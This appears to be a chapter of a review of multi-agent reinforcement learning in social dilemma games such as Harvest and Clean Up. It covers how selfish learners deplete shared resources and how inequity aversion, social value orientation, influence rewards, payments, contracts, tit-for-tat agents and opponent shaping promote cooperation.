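If four agents collect 40, 40, 10 and 10 apples in 1,000 steps and spend a combined 400 steps in time-out, their efficiency is 0.1, their equality is 0.7 and their peace is 3.6 out of a possible 4. Equality would be 0.25 if one agent had taken all 100 apples. Sustainability is about 500 if the agents picked at a steady rate, and below 200 if they stripped the map by step 200. None of these figures means much alone. For example, a group whose members each collected only one apple, in the last step, would have a sustainability of 1,000 but an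 efficiency of 0.004.

The twelve agents went through three phases during training. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, they had not yet learned to seek out apples. They wandered about, ate the apples they bumped into and left enough to grow back, so efficiency was near the highest it would ever be. They also tried the beam, but it earned them no reward and they soon stopped using it, so the peace measure rose.

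Then the agents got good at finding apples. Each headed for the densest clusters and picked as fast as it could, so the stock had no time to recover. At the low point of training, the map was bare about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered. Agents learned that when apples were scarce they could fire at a rival to put it in time-out, then take an apple it would have eaten. Later they also did this when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their starting levels. Agents in time-out do not eat, so more firing meant fewer agents were eating at any moment and the apples could grow back.

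Perolat and colleagues call the three phases naïvety, tragedy and maturity, and the name "maturity" has perhaps misled some readers. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, say the mature agents harvest in a way that balances immediate reward against preserving the stock. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attribute the recovery to agents shutting out competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. The original results support Wu and Silva's explanation. Peace fell as the harvest recovered, and when Perolat and colleagues ran the experiment without the beam, the agents often emptied the map before the end of the episode.

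The beam is hard to classify as cooperation or defection. In Gathering, firing it is the defecting move. In Commons Harvest, tagging another player deprives the victim of food but also relieves pressure on the food supply, and trained groups earned most when some members tagged and others did not.

### Territories

If removing rivals protects the apples, an agent that could permanently keep others out of an area should be able to harvest it as carefully as an agent that lives alone. Perolat and colleagues tested this by letting only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and kept its apples growing. It earned more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map.

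They then gave everyone the beam and changed the walls. Some maps had rooms with a single entrance, one had rooms with three, and one had no inner walls. Returns were more unequal on maps where rooms were easier to guard. On a map where each room had one door, the first agent to learn to keep others out pulled ahead for a long time before the rest caught up. When one room also had apples packed more closely, so they grew back faster, the others never caught up. On the maps with more doors or no walls, being first gave no such advantage.

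Like the agents, people divide up shared resources. Perolat and colleagues point to fisheries, and to laboratory games in which participants split a virtual commons into territories. The fishers at Alanya agreed to rotate their sites, but the agents could not make such an agreement because they had no way to communicate. They established private property by force, and who owned what depended on the order in which they happened to learn.

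### Clean Up

In Commons Harvest an agent can help the group by holding back, but in Clean Up someone has to clean a river. The river supplies water to a field in another part of the map, where apples grow. At every step there is a 50% chance that more waste appears in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow. Once waste covers 40% of the river, they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that point. Agents can remove waste with a beam, but they earn no reward for doing so.

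(Anyone who rebuilds the game from the 2018 appendix should know that it gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the "saturation" of the river. Taken literally, apples would then grow fastest in the dirtiest water. The main text makes clear that growth falls as waste rises, so x has to stand for how clean the river is.)

Hughes and colleagues trained five agents in this game with a different learning rule, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which adjusts the policy directly and uses estimates of the return only as a baseline for comparison. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed to reach a good outcome for the group, both here and in the 2018 version of Harvest.

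While an agent cleans, it is away from the field, and others eat any apples that grow there. If others are cleaning, it does better to stay in the field and eat. If nobody else is, its first efforts may produce no apples, and by the time some appear, it has to connect them with cleaning it did many steps earlier in another part of the map. Hughes and colleagues treat these as separate problems, one of collective action and one of working out which past action led to a reward. Their remedy changes the agents' reward function by adding an aversion to unequal rewards.

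Agents in both games could also punish each other with a beam that took 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. In Harvest this penalty replaced the time-out, and the change may be important. A hit in the 2017 game protected the apples immediately by removing the victim for 25 steps, whereas a penalized agent stays where it is and can keep eating. The shooter gains only if the victim learns from the penalty to eat less, so selfish agents had less reason to fire and could largely no longer recover the way the 2017 agents did. Hughes and colleagues also changed the learning rule, the growth rates and the number of agents, so one cannot tell which change kept the group from recovering.

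### Newer learners in the old games

Most recent work, apart from studies where language models play Clean Up and Harvest, uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like A3C, PPO adjusts the policy directly, but it keeps each change small. The recent experiments also change maps, group sizes and episode lengths, so they are not strict replications, but they do show which early findings hold with a different method.

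Self-interested learners still exhaust the commons when the group is large enough. Willis and colleagues trained PPO agents in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest with two to seven players. With two, three or four players, the apples kept growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents ate all the apples early on and none could grow back. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent who picks an apple keeps all of it but shares the loss of future growth with everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that the group loses 4.5 later apples when an agent picks one too many. In a group of four, the picker's share of that loss is about 1.1 apples, which is more than the one it gained. In a group of five, its share is 0.9, so it gains more than it loses.

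*SocialJax* has results for PPO agents on three Harvest maps and in Clean Up. This table compares agents that each received only their own reward with agents that all received the group's:

| Game | Mean return, own reward | Mean return, group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |

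On all three Harvest maps, the selfish agents left an average of fewer than two apples.

Willis and colleagues trained for 9,000 episodes at each group size, well past the point at which the 2017 agents began to recover, but their larger groups were still eating all the food on the map. In the *SocialJax* results, defensible rooms made almost no difference.

The third phase may therefore depend on the learning rule, although the maps and group sizes differed as well. If it does, one possible reason, though only a guess, is that agents with deep Q-networks keep taking a random action one time in ten. The beam is useless at first, but these agents are still trying it when apples become scarce and it becomes useful. A PPO agent may have given it up by then. The *SocialJax* training curves also come from agents that share one network, which makes it harder for a single agent to become the owner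 of a room while the others do something else.

Newer results in Clean Up seem to conflict. The selfish agents in *SocialJax* earned nothing, while those that Willis and colleagues trained earned more as the group grew, with no collapse. But the agents in the Willis study had a head start. Willis and colleagues found that agents had great difficulty discovering how to clean, because they had to keep at it for many steps before the first apple appeared. They therefore trained one agent in a version where the waste could never rise above 40%, so that any cleaning produced some apples, and started every agent from that agent's policy. They also slowed the pollution for small groups, since one agent cannot keep up with it at the normal rate.

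A score of zero in Clean Up could therefore mean that the agents were free-riding or that they never learned what the cleaning beam was for. The group-reward agents in *SocialJax* did learn this with the same learning rule, but that doesn't fully rule out the second explanation, because a shared reward makes the discovery easier. An agent that receives the group's reward gets a signal as soon as any agent eats an apple that its cleaning helped to grow. An agent that receives only its own reward must clean, cross the map and reach an apple before the others do, and it must do this by accident often enough to learn that cleaning leads to apples.

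## Changing rewards so that agents cooperate

Self-interested learners usually strip the orchard in Harvest and leave the river dirty in Clean Up. The most direct remedy is to change their reward. A learning algorithm maximises whatever reward it receives, and researchers can add their own terms to the points the game awards. Some of these terms make an agent's reward depend on how the others do. Other methods let agents reward or penalise each other, or make binding agreements, so that the extra incentive comes from another player.

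### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues took their addition from a model of fairness that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. People in that model dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side of the inequality they are on. With N players and payoffs r, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The α term is a penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead, or guilt. Like greed and fear, the words stand for terms in a formula.

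In the five-player river game, a player who cleans loses 5 and adds 2 to everyone's return, including their own. A player who free-rides on four cleaners therefore gets 8 while they get 3 each, and guilt over that gap of 5 subtracts 5β from the free-rider's reward. Cleaning would bring 5 with no gap, so the player prefers to clean once β exceeds 0.6. If nobody else cleans, a free-rider has no gap to feel guilty about, and a lone cleaner gets −3. With β at 1 and no envy, cleaning is better only if at least three of the other four clean. Guilt thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a five-player Stag Hunt, in which universal cleaning and universal free-riding are both equilibria.

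In a Markov game the players' rewards arrive at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a running score,

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where λ controls how fast old rewards fade. The two penalties compare these scores, which all agents can see, and the first term remains the reward of the current step. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A guilt weight of 0.05 looks negligible, but an apple stays in the running score for a long time. If the score kept 97% of its value from one step to the next, an apple eaten while the others ate nothing would cost about 1.7 points of guilt in all, which is more than the apple is worth.

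In Clean Up, selfish agents failed, but in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a large return. Envy brought no improvement there. In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, while a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing.

The difference comes from how an agent can respond to the gap in rewards. An agent that is ahead in Clean Up can close the gap fastest by cleaning, because that makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, being ahead is a poor sign of overharvesting, which depends on where the remaining apples are. An envious agent in Harvest can use its beam to fine a rival that is ahead. The fine arrives just after the rival has eaten too much, so the rival can learn to avoid overeating without connecting it to the apples running out hundreds of steps later. Fines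 are less useful in Clean Up, where they may discourage whatever the victim was doing but don't make cleaning more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the added reward. The benefits of guilt in Clean Up and envy in Harvest disappeared. This is good evidence that the penalties work partly by giving agents an early signal of distant consequences, in addition to changing which outcomes they prefer.

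Both motives have drawbacks. The envious agents saved the orchard, but the group lost a huge share of its return to fines. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Clean Up required most of the group to be guilty. In one of several small side experiments, two agents sat in separate rooms, and the poorer one could press a button that removed the richer one's apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so.

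### Caring about others to different degrees

Hughes and colleagues gave a group one motive at a time. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when agents differ in how much they care about others. Their measure, social value orientation, comes from social psychology and expresses a preferred division of rewards as an angle:

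θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent gets 10 and the others average 10, the angle is 45°. If the others average 5, it is about 27°. Each agent has a target angle and receives

U = own reward − w × |target − θ|,

where w sets how much the target matters. A target of 45° calls for equal shares and one of 90° for everything to go to the others. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic. Taken literally, the formula makes them slightly spiteful, since their penalty grows as the others earn more.

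They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when someone eats its last apple. The table gives the average total return of a group, and its equality on a scale where 1 means identical returns:

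| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Clean Up return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents rewarded for equal shares earned next to nothing in Clean Up. One reason may be that when everyone earns nothing, there is no inequality to correct, as in the second equilibrium of the guilty river players.

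Uniformly altruistic agents earned much more reward in total, but a few of them collected most of it. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them. Most agents settled into working for the group while a few specialised in eating, and they kept these roles whichever partners they had. Kelley and Thibaut, the psychologists behind the underlying theory, had noticed a similar pattern in two-player payoff tables in 1978. When one player acts altruistically, the other is often better off following its own payoffs than being altruistic too.

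McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. The median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up. But they trained no uniform population with a target of 75°, which was the mean target in the best mixed ones. The advantage may therefore come mostly from agents caring a great deal about others without being pure altruists, rather than from diversity. A better test compares mixed populations with the same mean but different spreads. In HarvestPatch, more spread went with higher median earnings when the mean was high (p = 0.03), but there was no clear effect in Clean Up (p = 0.30).

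Within a population, the targets did have the intended effect. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game and watched its members for 100 episodes. In the harvesting game, agents with higher targets took the last apple in a patch less often and kept more distance from each other, which spread the harvest over more patches. In Clean Up, they removed more waste and went to the river while there were still apples to pick.

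An agent's reward can also depend on how well some players do and not others. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* places agents in a social network and adds the rewards of selected neighbors to each agent's own. The choice of neighbors changed how often agents fired in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Clean Up. The purpose was to study these changes, not to resolve the dilemmas.

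### Players who are not alike

In both formulas, a gap in rewards counts as a sign that somebody is behaving selfishly. That is reasonable if the players are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* gives an example where they are not. Two prisoners face the usual bargain, but one has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If the prisoner with the record betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Judged only by years served, the betrayed partner is better off and so should feel guilty.

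The same mistake showed up in learned behavior. In one experiment ten agents played Harvest, and an apple was worth 0.5 to five of them and 1.5 to the other five. With inequity aversion, the low earners incurred such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners attacked the high earners with their beams, because a rival in time-out earns nothing and the gap shrinks.

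The proposed repair has three parts. Each agent's running score is first placed on a scale from its own lowest to its own highest value,

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far),

and the agents compare these scaled scores. On such a scale the betrayer above scores 1 and the betrayed partner 0, as they should. Second, a weight for each agent makes the social penalty heavier for those whose actions affect others more. Third, agents exchange scores only with those they can see, and pass on what they last heard about the rest.

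The researchers also tested the repair in Coins, where two agents collect coins of two colors. Any coin gives 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking one in the other agent's color reduces the other agent's reward by 2. If agents take coins regardless of color, half are the wrong color, so the average coin gives the pair 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. Selfish agents did average a return of zero when one had a reward advantage. Both agents learned to collect only their own color with the repaired inequity aversion, but not with the original version. In Harvest, the repair removed the difference in how often high and low earners were out of play.

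The scaling still has a weakness, because it uses the range of scores an agent has had so far in the episode, not the range it could have had. If others have kept an agent hungry from the start, its highest score may be 0.2. It would then count as doing as well as it can whenever it scores 0.2, and its scaled score would not show that it is deprived.

### Rewarding influence

The additions so far refer to other agents' rewards, which an agent may not be able to see. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried one that does not mention them. An agent receives extra reward when its action changes what others do next:

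reward = a × (points from the game) + b × (influence)

To calculate its influence on a partner, an agent compares two sets of probabilities for the partner's next action. One is the partner's response to what the agent actually did. The other is the average response over the actions that the agent could have taken instead. Influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, summed over all partners. Suppose a partner with two options would choose the first with probability 0.9 after the agent's actual move, but with probability 0.5 on average over its possible moves. The influence is then

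0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

If the partner would have done the same in any case, it is zero.

In both Clean Up and Harvest, groups with influence-seeking agents eventually collected significantly more reward than ordinary learners. They also beat a control group whose agents could see each other's actions but got no reward for influence, so the extra information alone does not explain the gain. In a Clean Up run that Jaques and colleagues examined, the influential agent had learned to signal by moving only when it was going after an apple. A partner that could not see the apple could infer from the movement that there was one.

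Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding agents for influence does not necessarily make them cooperate, since an agent can also affect others by getting in their way. They therefore gave agents a channel for messages and rewarded influence only through that channel. The recipients' actions were trained on game points alone, so a recipient had no reason to respond to messages that did not help it. Groups again collected more for most of training. However, a message that helps its recipient may not help the group. For example, a tip about where to find the last apples could speed up the destruction of a patch. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its influence from those predictions, so it no longer needed access to their policies.

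### Payments between agents

Agents can also reward each other. In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), which Yang and others introduced in 2020, each agent learns a function that rewards the others based on their actions. Nobody has to specify in advance which actions to reward or by how much, but agents need enough experience to learn this, and the amounts they learn suit the scale of the rewards they trained with.

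A simpler approach fixes the amount. Phan and others devised a scheme, MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of value x. It changes the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma to R + 2x for mutual cooperation, S + x for the lone cooperator, T − x for the lone defector and P for mutual defection. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) and tokens worth 2, the table becomes:

| Your reward with tokens | The other cooperates | The other defects |
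|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 7 | 2 |
| You defect | 2 | 1 |

Cooperation now gives a player a higher reward whatever the other player does. Multiplying every payoff in the game by ten only changes the units of the dilemma, but if the tokens stay the same, defection gives the higher reward again. A player gets 34 for cooperating and 38 for defecting against a cooperator, and 2 for cooperating and 10 for defecting against a defector.

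Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, designed a payment that adjusts itself. Their method, DRIVE, adds three operations to each step:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its neighbors what reward it has just received.
2. Each neighbor subtracts that figure from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
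3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbor subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

Take a defector who has just received 4 from a partner who cooperates every time and has averaged 0. The partner sends back 0 − 4 = −4. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the partner's rises to 4, so the two have swapped payoffs. If both cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero and nothing changes:

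| Your reward under DRIVE | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| You defect | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation dominates, and multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change that. However, the swap is complete only when one agent habitually exploits the other. If a partner suffers a single defection after 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, its average is 2.97, so the defector receives 2.97 instead of the 3 it would have received for cooperating. A first defection therefore reduces the defector's reward very little, and the deterrent grows only as the defections continue.

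Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the spatial games. The researchers then varied the size of the rewards during training, making them grow steadily, decay, change in sudden steps or oscillate. DRIVE's results hardly changed, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE got much worse in all but one case, and sometimes did worse than agents with no payments. LIO's results stayed steady in Coins with four agents but got worse in the other games.

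The comparison is less fair to inequity aversion, which also did badly. Altmann and colleagues ran it with the weights that had worked best in 2018, α = 5 and β = 0.05. In their matrix for the method, a lone defector gets T − β(T − S). With their payoffs, that falls below R only if β is greater than one third, so a guilt weight of 0.05 could not have removed greed from the matrix.

DRIVE also depends on agents reporting truthfully. An agent that reports a false difference can impose an undeserved penalty on a neighbor, and if no agent takes part in the exchange, they are all ordinary self-interested learners.

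### Contracts, sanctions and norms

In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proposed that learning agents use contracts that set out payments before play begins. According to *Fairness over Equality*, the agents exchange rewards depending on whether their actions are cooperative or defecting under the contract.

An invented contract for the river players shows how this can work. Anyone who does not clean pays 4 points, which the other four players share equally. If x others clean, a player who also cleans gets 2(x + 1) − 5 from the river and 4 − x in payments. One who does not clean gets 2x, pays 4 and also receives 4 − x. These sums come to x + 1 and x:

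| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if you clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Return if you do not | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Cleaning lowered a player's return by 3 without the contract, but with the contract it raises the return by 1, whatever the other players do. Everyone therefore cleans and gets a return of 5, and no one has to give up any reward under the contract.

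Whether players would sign the contract is a harder question. If it takes effect only when all five agree, each player gets 5 with the contract and 0 without it, so signing is easy to justify. If it binds only those who sign, a player who stays out while the other four clean gets 8, and the four get 3 each. Each player would then prefer to be the one who doesn't sign, so the original dilemma recurs in the decision to sign.

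Someone must also decide what counts as cleaning. The invented game has two options, but an agent on a grid may fire the cleaning beam twice and then leave. *Fairness over Equality* points out that classifying behavior as cooperation or defection often requires a central judge with more information than any player has.

Groups can manage without a written rule if their members punish what others disapprove of. Vinitsky and others (2023) built agents that learn their group's norms from the sanctions they observe, and come to disapprove of an action in situations where other agents are likely to disapprove of it too. The sanctions don't show whether a norm is useful, so a group that happened to start by punishing cleaners could presumably go on doing so. Köster and others (2022) reported that spurious norms, which have no use in themselves, helped artificial agents learn to comply with rules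 and enforce them.

### Losing cooperation after learning it

Most of these experiments evaluate a method by how well agents do late in training. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, asked whether cooperation survives if training continues. They began with pairs of agents that already cooperated, trained them further and tested them at regular intervals. They counted five failed tests in a row as a loss of cooperation.

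Hao and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.25 and 4 in two games, MinEx and CleanUp-lite. MinEx is about specialising and trading. CleanUp-lite is a small version of Clean Up in which the agents had learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher. Scaling the rewards doesn't change any player's best response, so any effect must come from the learning process.

Many learning agents have one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates returns, and both often rely on the same layers of a neural network. When the critic corrects its estimates, it can alter the layers that the policy uses. Hao and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that blocks the critic's corrections from reaching the shared layers and with agents that have no critic:

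| Runs that lost cooperation | Shared layers | Corrections blocked | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinEx, normal rewards | 30 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| MinEx, rewards × 4 | 60 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| CleanUp-lite, normal rewards | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CleanUp-lite, rewards × 4 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The choice of optimiser also affected whether agents kept cooperating, so the critic alone does not explain the losses of cooperation. The MinEx runs in the table used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each adjustment to the network, while the CleanUp-lite runs used plain gradient descent. When the researchers swapped the optimisers, no MinEx run lost cooperation, but every CleanUp-lite run did, even those without a critic.

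These experiments added no social motive, but their results matter for methods that do. A penalty with a weight of 5 changes the size of the reward as well as the behavior it favors, and in some of these runs size alone was enough to undo cooperation. Cooperation at the end of training therefore does not show that the incentive will keep the agents cooperating.

### Is the dilemma solved or removed?

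One objection to most of this work is that if a researcher changes the rewards until defecting is no longer advantageous, the agents' cooperation shows only that they can maximise a reward, which was already known.

The theory that McKee and colleagues draw on distinguishes the "given" matrix, which contains the payoffs the rules award, from the "effective" matrix, which contains the payoffs players act on after their preferences have transformed the given ones. We can apply the test for a social dilemma to the effective matrix. A pure altruist in the prisoner's dilemma acts on the partner's payoffs, so its effective values are R = 3, S = 4, T = 0 and P = 1. Greed and fear are both −3, so there is no longer a dilemma. DRIVE's agents have no altruistic motive by design, but they end up with the same matrix in the prisoner's dilemma because the exchange gives each agent the other's payoff.

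Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about agents that all receive the group's total reward, writing that this "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". They defend inequity aversion as a model of people. Many people seem to dislike inequality. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give an anonymous stranger, most give between 10% and 50%, although a selfish player would give nothing. If evolution has left people with such preferences, it is reasonable to ask whether those preferences are enough to sustain cooperation in an environment that extends over space and time.

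Changing the rewards did not always make agents cooperate. Guilt hardly helped in Harvest, envy did not help in Clean Up, and agents that wanted equal shares let the river stay dirty. An agent with a motive to cooperate still has to learn how to act on it, and often needs other agents to learn this too.

The 2018 agents, however, have two weaknesses as a model of people. Hughes and colleagues chose the values of α and β that gave the strongest results in the games, whereas a model of human preferences should take them from human behavior. They also found that selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, which makes it harder to explain how guilt could have spread. They left open whether agents would acquire an aversion to inequality if evolution, rather than a researcher, selected their rewards.

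The other reply is to let agents work out the incentives themselves. If an agent learns to pay its neighbors because the payments raise its own return, nobody has built in a preference for fairness. But researchers can also build their preferences into a learned incentive. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), two agents harvested a shared tree of 16 apples, and the researchers scored each episode by how well the pair withstood disruptions. The score combined consumption, remaining apples, inequality and hunger. An algorithm then searched for a reward function that gave higher totals to the episodes with better scores, so the researchers had still decided what the reward should favor. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own exhausted the apples less often and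 kept up their performance under disruption.

These cases differ in whether an agent that cared only about the original payoffs would keep the change if it could drop it. A river player with a guilt weight of 1 among four cleaners cleans and gets 5. Without guilt it would free-ride and get 8, so it would drop the guilt if it could. Under a contract that lapses for everyone if one player leaves, the same player would get 5 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it would stay. By this standard, the contract solves the players' problem as they see it, while guilt works only if they cannot get rid of it.

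In the second case, the researcher still provides a contract that cannot be broken once signed. Agents that can accept or reject a contract are not quite as bound by fixed terms as the two prisoners were. But the river players only have to sign a finished contract, whereas the fishers at Alanya worked out their own rules and enforced them themselves.

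## Reciprocity and learning to influence other learners

Contracts and payments give agents a reason to cooperate by changing what they receive. Reciprocity can give them a reason without changing the game's rewards, because an agent can treat a partner according to what that partner did. An episode of 1,000 steps leaves plenty of time for this. For example, if one picker locks the other out of the orchard at step 100, the victim can retaliate at step 150 and return to peaceful picking by step 200.

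### Why selfish learners give up reciprocity

An invented example shows why independent learners seldom end up reciprocating. Agents A and B repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. With these numbers, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. After B cooperates, A cooperates with probability x in the next round. After B defects, A defects. B cooperates with probability y in every round. Over a long game, A cooperates in a share xy of the rounds, so the average payoffs per round are

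A: 1 + 3y − xy

B: 1 + 3xy − y

B's payoff changes at the rate 3x − 1 as y rises, so B gains by cooperating more whenever x is above one third. A's payoff falls at the rate y as x rises. An independent learner in A's position takes y as given, so it can learn only that returning favors lowers its payoff. It therefore lowers x, and once x is below one third, B stops cooperating too. Both end up with a payoff of 1.

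Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) add in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that a conditional policy needs some memory, since an agent that sees only the present state usually can't tell how its partner behaved earlier. But memory doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players remember one round, learners can be drawn more strongly to mutual defection than to the equilibria that sustain cooperation.

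### Tit-for-tat built from learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore constructed a reciprocating agent instead of waiting for one to emerge. They called the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works like this:

1. Before it meets a partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. When both copies receive the sum of the two players' rewards, they learn to cooperate. When each receives only its own, they learn to defect.
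2. In the real game the agent starts with the cooperative policy. If the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from that move and many times from the cooperative one, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained, and the agent adds it to a running debit.
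3. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent works out how many steps of its defecting policy would cost the partner more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1. It defects for that long.
4. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

Suppose a partner gains 1 point by cheating, α is 2, and the partner loses 0.1 points for each step of punishment. The agent must then defect for 21 steps to take away more than 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a fully informed partner does best to cooperate with an ideal version of this agent, provided that the partner would lose enough from lasting mutual defection compared with the most it could gain from a single deviation.

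They tested the method in Coins, now better known as the Coin Game, where any coin is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, but one in the other player's color costs that player 2. They used a five-by-five grid, and during training the game ended at random, after 500 steps on average. The table compares amTFT with plain cooperation, plain defection and a "grim" strategy that defects forever after the first move its cooperative policy would not have made:

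| Strategy | Return when playing a copy of itself | Result against a defector, compared with defecting too | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. The grim strategy failed because it counted any departure from its own policy as defection. A player can reach a coin by many harmless routes, and two grim players soon mistook each other's detours for defection. The debit in amTFT stays near zero for such a detour because the partner gains nothing from it. The results followed the same pattern in a version of the video game Pong in which a player lost 2 points whenever the opponent scored.

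A persistent defector can exploit amTFT again after every punishment, which explains the −16. However, amTFT did well against a partner that was still learning. Selfish learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to take every coin, but those paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players earned more.

The agent's designers supplied much of this. They defined cooperation as whatever maximises the total reward, which is reasonable in a symmetric game but less so when players differ. The agent also needs a simulator of the game and has to know its partner's rewards.

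### Learning from the other agent's next step

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) objected that this kind of reciprocity is coded into the agent by hand. Their method, LOLA, is the first example of opponent shaping, in which a learner takes into account how its behavior changes what other learners will learn.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the other agent has taken one learning step. It assumes that this step follows the slope of the other agent's own return, so Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the step size and ∇₂ means the slope with respect to θ₂. For small steps, the resulting update is

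change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's learning, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would benefit from that.

In the example above, A's x takes the place of θ₁ and B's y takes the place of θ₂. The three slopes are ∇₁V₁ = −y, ∇₂V₁ = 3 − x and ∇₁∇₂V₂ = 3, so A changes x in proportion to

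−y + 3η(3 − x).

If x and y are both 0.5 and η is 0.2, this comes to −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. An ordinary learner would reduce x, but the LOLA agent raises it until it reaches 1, which is tit-for-tat. B then learns to cooperate in every round, and both get 3. If η were very small, the second term would be too small to outweigh the first, so the agent learns to reciprocate only if it expects its partner to learn fast enough.

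Foerster and colleagues ran the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 per round. Independent learners averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection. When LOLA agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, the probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

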